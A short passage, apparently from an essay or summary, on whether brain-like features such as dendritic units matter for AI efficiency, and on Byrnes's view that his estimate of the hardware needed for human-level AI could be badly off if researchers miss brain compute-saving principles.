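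Networks with dendritic units did some tasks with fewer parameters than standard networks, but a few equations for slow memory and mixing inputs captured the useful part of the biology. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is that AI researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computing and will make up for it with brute force. Machines could then still reach human level, but they would need far more hardware than a gaming PC.
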